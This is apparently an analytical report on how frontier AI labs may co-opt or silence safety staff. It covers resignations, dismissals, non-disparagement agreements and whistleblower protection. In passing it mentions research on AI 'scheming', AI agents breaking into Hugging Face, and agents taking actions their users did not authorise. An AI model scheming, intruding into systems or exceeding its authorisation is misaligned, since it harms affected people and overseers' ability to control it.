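A similar process at a lab might begin when managers describe safety as product reliability. They would then set up evaluation teams and publish a safety framework, and later weaken the framework when it put the lab at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause resembles the last stage, though not all of the company's stated reasons were commercial.

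OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits this pattern less well, because the company accepted delays to its own research. It may have done so because the Hugging Face attack caused it trouble within days, whereas much of the harm from a company's emissions falls on other people years later. If so, labs may keep taking seriously the dangers that could soon hurt them, while their commitments on more distant dangers weaken.

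Wright and Nyberg concluded that society should not rely on companies to regulate themselves and needs mandatory limits on fossil fuels. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked government for help. This is some evidence against the idea that their employers had fully co-opted them, because staff who thought the company was handling the problem adequately would have had less reason to ask.

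### What staff come to believe

Hirschman argued that immigrants to the United States had sacrificed so much to leave home that they felt compelled to like their new country, and so put off admitting any doubts. A researcher who has given up a university career and disappointed friends to join a lab may likewise be slow to conclude that joining was a mistake. But Hirschman also thought that once such people could no longer suppress their doubts, they would object with unusual force, to make the place live up to its image. A recruit's silence during the first year is therefore weak evidence that the lab has won her over for good.

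Senior Anthropic staff have publicly said that they see a high risk of human extinction, so working at a lab does not always make people think AI is safe. Critics can answer that staff's beliefs about what the company should do matter more, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still find a reason to approve every launch.

Whether employment causes that second belief is harder to establish, because people who think labs should stop are less likely to apply to them. A survey might find that lab staff oppose a pause more often than outsiders do, even if nobody changed their mind after being hired. Statements that staff made before joining, such as Joe Carlsmith's, are more useful. If he later rejects his view that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, readers can see what changed and judge his reasons.

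Researchers outside the labs have their own biases. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that researchers worried about AI may be prone to read too much into apparent misbehaviour, and that a small, close-knit group produces most of the work. Many nonprofits also depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Disagreement between outsiders and lab staff therefore does not prove that the lab has distorted its staff's judgement, though outsiders do not hold shares that would lose value if AI development were paused.

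### The domesticated dissenter

People can also lose their influence without changing their beliefs. Thomson calls this "the domestication of dissenters". George Ball, a senior State Department official, doubted the Vietnam War. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson supposes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

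Hirschman took up this account when discussing why American officials so rarely resign in protest. He added that giving a dissenter an official role makes their objections predictable, so colleagues can discount them in advance. Something similar could happen to an evaluator who asks for more time before every launch. Her managers may listen politely, record her concern and keep the launch date, and everyone may leave the meeting feeling that the company has taken safety seriously.

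Thomson concedes that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent. Dissenters who stay are hard to judge mainly because nobody can observe what managers would have done without their objections. A lab's records could still provide some evidence. If an evaluator objected to ten launches and managers never changed a date, a test or a safeguard, her role was probably ceremonial. If they changed something for two of the launches, it would matter whether those two were among the most dangerous.

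Formal consequences make an objection harder to ignore. Ball's objections had none, whereas doubts about Astra triggered the safeguards in OpenAI's framework.

### The credibility that staff provide

Tobacco companies tried to confuse the public about whether smoking causes cancer. Transformer points out that safety-washing works differently, because AI companies admit the danger and ask the public to trust them with it. Well-known safety researchers make that request more convincing, even if they never repeat it.

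Thomson says the White House also used doubters more directly, often having them answer the war's critics because they understood those critics. A colleague who shared Thomson's doubts spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations for the war, including letters and meetings with worried clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title. Companies have also brought critics inside. *Challenging the saga of corporate climate champions*, a review of a book by Wright and Nyberg, cites campaign groups' representatives in fossil-fuel companies as an example of "the incorporation of adversaries".

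Even sincere public criticism by safety staff at frontier labs can improve their employer's reputation, provided that the company tolerates it and does not have to change anything in response. When Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he gave outsiders a reason to trust the company less, but some readers may have trusted it more because it let him say so.

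Whether the company deserves that reputation depends on what it does. An outsider who trusts a lab because good researchers work there should ask what those researchers can stop, and whether they ever have. OpenAI earned some credibility in August 2026 by holding back its own work. Hiring a respected critic is much weaker evidence, because a lab would make the same announcement whether it planned to listen to him or wanted only his name.

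### A researcher who comes to oppose a pause

A hypothetical researcher joins a lab to slow the AI race. She says publicly that the lab should pause before building AI that can do AI research without human help. Two years later she invents a training method that halves how often AI agents take actions that their users did not authorise. Customers like the safer agents, sales rise and the lab promotes her. She now opposes a pause. Critics say the lab has co-opted her, but she says she changed her mind because her discovery changed the facts.

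These events alone do not show who is right. A researcher who had made a real breakthrough and one who had grown comfortable could both have followed this path. More detailed facts would help:

| Question | Evidence of a reasoned change of mind | Evidence of co-optation |
|---|---|---|
| When did she change her mind? | After seeing test results, and before her promotion | After her promotion, with no new results |
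| Does the method address her original fear? | It also works on models that do AI research | She has tested it only on today's commercial agents |
| What does she want from rival labs? | They should adopt the method or pause | Nobody should pause, and her lab should keep the method secret |
| What would make her support a pause again? | She names a test result in advance and keeps her word | She explains away each bad result |

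The second question is probably the most revealing, because it depends less on guesses about her motives. Her method reduces unauthorised actions by current agents, while her original fear concerned much more capable systems. If she has no evidence that the method works on such systems, her discovery does not justify her new position, even if she sincerely believes it does. The timing is weaker evidence, because a promotion may follow a discovery within weeks and an honest person may need months to rethink a public position.

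It would also help to know what other experts conclude from the same results. Suppose 60% of lab researchers who study the results oppose a pause, compared with 40% of equally qualified outsiders. If the outsiders' opinions reflect the evidence, then about a third of the opposition inside labs (20 of the 60 percentage points) has some other cause. That cause could be company shares, status, or the tendency of people who dislike pauses to join labs. The comparison would not show whether this researcher belonged to that third.

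Her own sense of integrity cannot settle whether the lab has co-opted her either. *The Inner Struggle* (2025), an article about co-optation in social movements, uses the term "moral authenticity" for the importance people place on acting like the kind of person they want to be. She may feel that she has stayed true to herself, because she joined to make AI safer and has done so. But the lab may still have averted a threat by hiring her. It can now cite a former pause advocate whenever someone proposes a pause, including one for labs that do not use her method. She can be useful to the company in this way even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

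She has also changed the lab, since its agents now behave better than they did before she arrived. How much power she gained will become clearer if her method fails on the next model. The lab has given her real power if she can then delay the launch, but only the symbols of power if all she can do is write a memo while the sales team keeps using her name.

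## Exit and what resignations achieve

A safety researcher who thinks a lab values her only for her reputation can resign so that the lab no longer benefits from it. Hirschman called leaving an unsatisfactory organisation "exit" and compared it with "voice", or objecting. Whether exit or voice does more good at a frontier lab depends largely on who leaves, where they go, and how much attention the public is paying at the time.

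### How exit affects voice

Hirschman's 1970 book is about firms and other organisations that are getting worse but could still recover. When customers or members leave, which he calls exit, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. They learn more from objections, which he calls voice, but objecting takes effort and managers may ignore it. People who can easily exit have less reason to use voice.

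Easy exit also tends to remove the people who care most about quality. They often leave first, and they would have been the most persistent critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with them. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railways could fall back on public money. A lab with eager investors and many applicants could be in a similar position. Suppose five members of a 20-person safety team regularly object to launches, and four of them take jobs elsewhere. The team has lost 20% of its staff but 80% of its regular objectors. The lab may fill the posts within a month, but the new hires may not object as often.

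Loyalty to a lab keeps some safety researchers there long enough to object. It helps most when they could still leave, because managers have little to fear from a critic who will never go. The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023 could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

Loyalty can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman noticed that members of an organisation capable of great public harm may stay to prevent something worse, and that this reason can seem stronger as the organisation deteriorates. A safety researcher could use the same reason to justify staying at a lab whether it is careful or reckless.

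Nobody can fully exit from a frontier lab. A researcher who fears human extinction is in as much danger after resigning as before, whereas a passenger who gives up on a railway no longer suffers from its delays. Hirschman thought that people who are still affected by an organisation after leaving it have a reason to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside. Such a public resignation combines exit with voice.

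### Staying, threatening to leave and leaving in public

In an invented example, one point is the benefit of one safety test that a lab would otherwise have skipped. An evaluator who stays and keeps arguing gains two points over the next year. If she instead threatens to resign unless the lab adopts a testing rule worth five points, there is a 30% chance that managers agree. She would then keep her usual influence as well, for a total of seven points. If they refuse, she resigns publicly, which ends her influence inside the lab but has a 10% chance of creating outside pressure worth ten points.

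| Choice | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and keep arguing | 2 | 2.0 |
| Threaten to leave, and resign in public if managers refuse | 30% × 7 + 70% × 1 | 2.8 |
| Resign in public at once | 10% × 10 | 1.0 |

The threat is the best choice here because managers have a fair chance of giving in. If she were easy to replace and that chance were only 5%, the threat would be worth 1.3 points and continuing to argue would be better. If managers already ignored everything she said, staying would be worth nothing, and even a public resignation that was unlikely to work would be better.

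Public attention matters too. If a resignation had a 40% chance of creating outside pressure, resigning at once would be worth 4 points and threatening to resign would be worth 4.9, even if managers were no more willing to give in than before. They would probably be more willing, since they would have more to lose.

The example leaves out her personal losses, such as unvested shares, and the chance that a threat turns her managers against her. It also assumes that she would carry out her threat. If they refuse and she stays, they learn that they can ignore her next one. Timing also matters. Alex Turner wanted Google's chief scientist to make such a threat before the company signed its Pentagon contract. His own resignation came after the signing, too late to influence the negotiations.

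### Where people go

Leavers affect their old lab and its rivals differently depending on what they do next.

| Kind of exit | What the person does | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet exit | Leaves without public criticism | The lab loses a possible critic and outsiders learn nothing | Rarely documented |
| Public exit | Leaves and explains what is wrong | Outsiders learn of the dispute | Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 |
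| Exit to a rival | Joins a competing lab | Skills and perhaps caution move between labs | Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic to OpenAI, 2026 |
| Exit to found a rival | Starts a new lab | The old lab has a new competitor | Anthropic's founders, 2021 |

One person can do more than one of these. Leike criticised OpenAI in public and joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Quiet exits are probably common, but the public record doesn't show how common. PC Gamer named three people who left Anthropic in early 2026, shortly before a much more public resignation there, and seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. One was Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI hired to lead its Preparedness team. His move weakened safety work at Anthropic, at least until someone replaced him, but it may have helped OpenAI's safety work more than it hurt Anthropic's. A safety researcher's move to a rival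 lab is therefore weak evidence that the industry has become less careful.

Anthropic is the most important case of people leaving a lab to found a rival. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, and that it has long pitched itself as the more responsible lab. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, expressed a clear preference for exit over voice. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

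Anthropic's founders gained a lab in which they could make the rules, and their 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. But their departure meant that, before OpenAI became a large commercial business, it lost several senior people who took safety seriously. It also gave OpenAI a competitor. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic says it had held back an early version of that chatbot to avoid speeding up the race. If both accounts are right, Anthropic contributed to the race despite holding back its chatbot.

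Whether founding Anthropic reduced risk depends on what its founders could have achieved by staying at OpenAI, which nobody can observe. They might have slowed OpenAI down, or they might have lost the same arguments that later safety staff lost.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He also said his team had struggled to get compute. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

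Leike's complaint was specific enough for journalists to check, and Kahn's sources later confirmed it. But OpenAI disbanded the team, so its researchers lost their shared base for raising objections. Later in May, OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee. Leike's criticism may have prompted this, or the board may have planned it anyway, since the company had just started training its next major model.

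Superalignment's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, announced his departure the same week. Lichtenberg links it to disputes over how much priority to give safety, but Sutskever did not. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Founding a rival with its own approach to safety may suggest that he had lost that confidence, but he might also have wanted his own laboratory for other reasons. People still at OpenAI could not use his friendly farewell in arguments with their managers.

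Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI Readiness, left OpenAI in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Leaving a lab may increase the influence of someone who writes about policy, because lawmakers can discount advice from a company's employee. An evaluator whose work depends on access to unreleased models would usually lose more by leaving.

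Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 after refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. That August, he told Fortune that he estimated the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, as people individually gave up. Hirschman's theory predicts this pattern, in which the people most worried about an organisation leave it first.

Kokotajlo's estimate is now only of historical interest. Kokotajlo, a critic, decided for himself whose work counted, and his estimate excludes anyone hired since. Zico Kolter of OpenAI's board gave a 2026 figure of about 200 people working on safety. That is about twelve times Kokotajlo's estimate, but Kolter probably included many kinds of work that Kokotajlo left out, so the difference is not evidence of a twelvefold recovery. Neither number shows how many of these employees would oppose a launch.

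### Three resignations in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he wrote in his resignation letter that he had achieved what he hoped to and was proud of his work, but that the "world is in peril" from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He wrote that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example. He planned to study poetry and "become invisible for a period of time". Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

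PC Gamer mocked the letter as "vagueposting". That was unkind, since the writer may have been bound by confidentiality or may not have meant to accuse anyone. But vagueness limits what a resignation can achieve, because managers can't correct a fault that nobody has named and journalists can't check whether it exists.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI that week for a much narrower reason. The company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses and their relationships, and Hitzig wrote in a New York Times essay that she feared advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what it knew about them. She proposed alternatives, including independent oversight of how the company used conversations. OpenAI said that advertisements would be clearly labelled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and went ahead with the test.

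In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's contract with the Pentagon. She accepted some military uses of AI, but said that domestic surveillance without a judge's approval and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. She also objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the safeguards. OpenAI kept the contract, answering that it allowed responsible uses in national security and ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

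Hitzig and Kalinowski each stated a clear objection, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's answer. Neither stopped the decision she objected to. Both left after OpenAI had decided, when reversing the decision would have meant giving up expected revenue or breaking with a powerful customer. The resignations might still have made managers more careful about the next such decision, but outsiders couldn't see that.

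### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it that evening in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, not safety, for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic therefore lost someone who made models more capable, whereas OpenAI had lost someone who was trying to make them safe when Leike left. Resignations would weaken caution inside the labs less if all the researchers who resigned did Coxon's kind of work.

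*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts, in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase their fears carefully in the press but express them in private. He said Anthropic's staff carry on because they believe no one else will act responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the workplace messaging system. He argued that only extraordinary confidence that there was no better path would justify trying to solve alignment in a hurry.

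He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American labs to slow down more achievable. He wrote that preventing a global race would be harder and might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

In an interview with Time magazine that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said no single discovery had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. He cited AI's recent results in mathematics, which he had studied at Cambridge, and feared a feedback loop if AI became as good at AI research. He said he "definitely" regretted his part in advancing the technology, though the world had looked very different three years earlier.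 At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to build their successors.

One researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety gave up his shares in the company by leaving. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their vested shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he is unlikely to have been trying to raise their value, since he had just accused that company of gambling with human lives. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have misjudged the risk.

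Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. His charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly is consistent with this if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible even for a lab that follows its own safety rules. His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke any rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, likewise notes that Coxon did not call the labs' safety work fake.

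### How colleagues and the companies responded

Three safety researchers still employed at Anthropic supported much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was not acting responsibly.

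The episode fits a revision that Hirschman later made to his theory. In a 1993 article on the collapse of East Germany, he observed that the mass flight of citizens in 1989 had encouraged those who remained to protest. Exit and voice had strengthened each other because people were leaving publicly. Coxon's colleagues could have said earlier what they said in September, and some had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. But his public resignation gave them something to endorse and an occasion to be much blunter, which a quiet one would not have done.

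Most colleagues who shared Coxon's worries stayed. He told Time that he had discussed his decision with many of them, and that they broadly agreed about the risks but there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He described them as accepting that the race was happening and trying to do their own work as safely as possible. This differs from loyalty in Hirschman's sense, which includes some hope that the organisation will improve. People who have lost that hope may neither leave nor object. This is one leaver's description of those who stayed, and it may be unfair to colleagues who were raising objections he didn't know about.

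Neither company immediately responded to journalists. According to Huamani, Anthropic had recently said that it was putting safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflicted. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. If that account is right, the two men disagreed mainly about what to do. A company can hardly deny a warning its own chief executive shares, but his agreement also protects it, because critics now gain little by showing that the danger is real and have to show that stopping would reduce it.

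Other critics rejected the warning itself. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, called it "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon answered that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements, and Time noted that Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported a more serious charge, that the labs exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. This could apply to an executive with billions of dollars in shares, but it explains little about an employee who gave up his. The Axios journalists wrote that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months, but conceded that nobody outside could validate such vague warnings.

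### What changed after Coxon left

Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reports. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, demanded action. Their proposals ranged from a special session of Congress to a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Another senator proposed a select committee on AI, which most of Solender's sources thought had a decent chance.

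The people who controlled Congress's timetable showed much less urgency. The House of Representatives had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on data centres rather than a broader AI bill. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

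The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had a more concrete effect, bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill. By early December, however, no major proposal to regulate frontier AI had become federal law. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council had also asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

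There is little sign that the resignation hurt Anthropic commercially. Ten weeks later, the company completed the largest share sale on record. Investors may have given the warning little weight, or thought that a technology powerful enough to frighten its makers would also be profitable.

### Why a larger audience proves little

The audience for Coxon's announcement was many times larger than for earlier resignations. Lichtenberg gives the figures for Leike and Sharma, and Axios gives Coxon's on the day after he posted.

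| Resignation | Views of the post on X | Main documented result |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Outsiders learned that his team had been short of compute |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | News coverage, but no clear change in policy |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 115 million | Colleagues spoke out and politicians proposed laws |

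Coxon's post thus had about 19 times as many views as Leike's, and by 13 September paddo put its total at 169 million, or 28 times as many. View counts overstate readership, because X can count the same person more than once and many who saw the post will have scrolled past it. They are also a poor measure of what readers learned. Leike had revealed a shortage inside OpenAI that reporters could investigate, while Coxon, as Gizmodo points out, acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what AI's leaders believed.

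Coxon's resignation may have had more effect than others partly because of its timing. He wrote more plainly than Sharma, gave up more money than most, and had colleagues who confirmed his account. But the public had also lived through the attack on Hugging Face and read about *Pacing the Frontier* that summer. Axios noted that only days before he posted, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned that AI was entering a frightening phase.

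Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres. Several polling series show opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, as Sharma left or soon afterwards. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Such people might have been readier to believe the worst of AI companies, but the polls do not show this, since people can oppose data centres over electricity rates without having any opinion about the risk of human extinction.

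Chance may also have helped Coxon's post spread. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A few influential accounts might have shared the post early, and others then shared it because so many people were talking about it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the post's 115 million views don't make Coxon's estimate of the danger any more credible than Leike's or Sharma's.

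Comparing the three resignations can't show which of these explanations is right, because they differed in date, wording, employer and what the person leaving gave up. Two similar announcements in the same month would make a fairer comparison. Researchers could also ask the politicians who proposed laws in September what they had been drafting in August. If most of the bills were already under way, Coxon's resignation mainly gave their sponsors a good time to announce them. If several sponsors began only after reading his posts, that would be stronger evidence that his resignation changed what they did.

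## Confidentiality, dismissal and whistleblower protection

Jacob Coxon was able to criticise Anthropic publicly on the day he left. Other lab researchers have signed contracts that forbid them from ever criticising their employer, or have lost their jobs soon after raising an objection. The companies usually deny punishing anyone for speaking up, and the documents needed to check this are confidential.

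### How a company can limit voice

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, forbids an employee to reveal the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it reveals nothing private. News reports often confuse the two. A former researcher who says on television that a lab's published safety framework is weak may have broken a non-disparagement agreement, though she has revealed no secret. If she tells a friend that an unreleased model performed very well in tests, she has broken a confidentiality agreement, even though the remark is favorable to the company.

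Shares can make either kind of agreement harder to defy. Employees who leave a lab early normally lose their unvested shares, as Coxon did. Threatening to cancel vested shares is harsher, because those shares are pay for work the employee has already done.

Most American employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without needing a special contract.

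### Telling secrecy from silencing

Labs have good reasons to keep some secrets. A rival could copy a training method, and a detailed account of how AI agents broke into Hugging Face could help other attackers. Many safety staff want labs to guard such information more closely because they worry that someone could steal a dangerous model.

A company silences its staff when it uses confidentiality contracts to avoid embarrassment or debate. One test of a confidentiality rule is whether it restricts good news as well as bad. Another is whether employees can still report a danger to someone with the power to act on it. A temporary ban on describing an unrepaired security flaw does well on both tests, but a lifelong ban on criticism fails at least the first because it leaves employees free to praise the company.

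Many disputes are hard to classify because one document can contain both a secret and a warning. A memo arguing that a new model is difficult to monitor will probably describe how the model works. If an employee sends it to an outside expert, the company has a legitimate reason to discipline her, even if its managers mainly wanted to suppress the argument. The company can't prove its case to the public without publishing the memo, and it owes its staff some privacy, so its statement might be almost the same whether it was punishing the disclosure or retaliating for the warning.

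### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

An early case concerned AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several others on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions for staying. She also complained to an internal mailing list about Google's treatment of women and minority staff.

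In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru that it accepted her resignation immediately, and it objected to a message she had sent to a mailing list. Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said a paper she had co-written had reached reviewers too late and ignored relevant work. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice, and more than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter.

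Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts may be true. An employee who gathers evidence of mistreatment often has to copy documents that belong to the employer, which gives the company a breach to cite whatever its motive for the dismissal.

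The paper came out the next month anyway, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the shares he risked at nearly $2 million.

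After the news site Vox described the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released most former employees from the agreement. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing similar terms, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

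OpenAI said it had never cancelled any shares, but the threat could still have kept former employees quiet. If every departing employee signed the agreement, the company would never need to carry it out. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a former employee was content or barred by contract from criticising the company. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used non-disparagement clauses, in some severance agreements, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

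In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks;
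- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. An employee might decide that a channel had failed even though managers had listened carefully and disagreed. But if only the company can decide when a channel has failed, it can keep a complaint under review until after the launch. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

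### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and said it was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone.

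The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. Someone whose job is to question new products may object to one every month, so any dismissal would come soon after an objection. It would help to know whether the male employee complained before or after Beiermeister opposed adult mode, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against managers who supported its launches. OpenAI has a reason to withhold some of this, because the employee who complained has a right to privacy.

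Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but accept that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. They argue that this difficulty discourages other staff. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who know only the public facts can't rule out retaliation.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 drew much more attention. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on agreements between labs to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter made popular.

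The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). If so, OpenAI had an obvious reason to protect it. But the company has not publicly identified the information or the people who received it.

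The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table lists the allegations with the researchers' answers. Because the company's statements were general, the specific allegations come from what the researchers say OpenAI told them and from rumours they had heard.

| Subject | Allegation | Researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him this was why it dismissed him | The investigation required close contact, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
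| Contact with other safety groups | Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke to them too much and implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He shared none, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave her access to it as the reason | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |
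| A press article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model | Rumour that the three were the source | They were not, and the article harmed their own work |
| A board-level memo | Rumour that they had shared it | OpenAI never raised this with them |

Wang's account is the most detailed. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, nothing marked them as someone else's, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access. Korbak and colleagues also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

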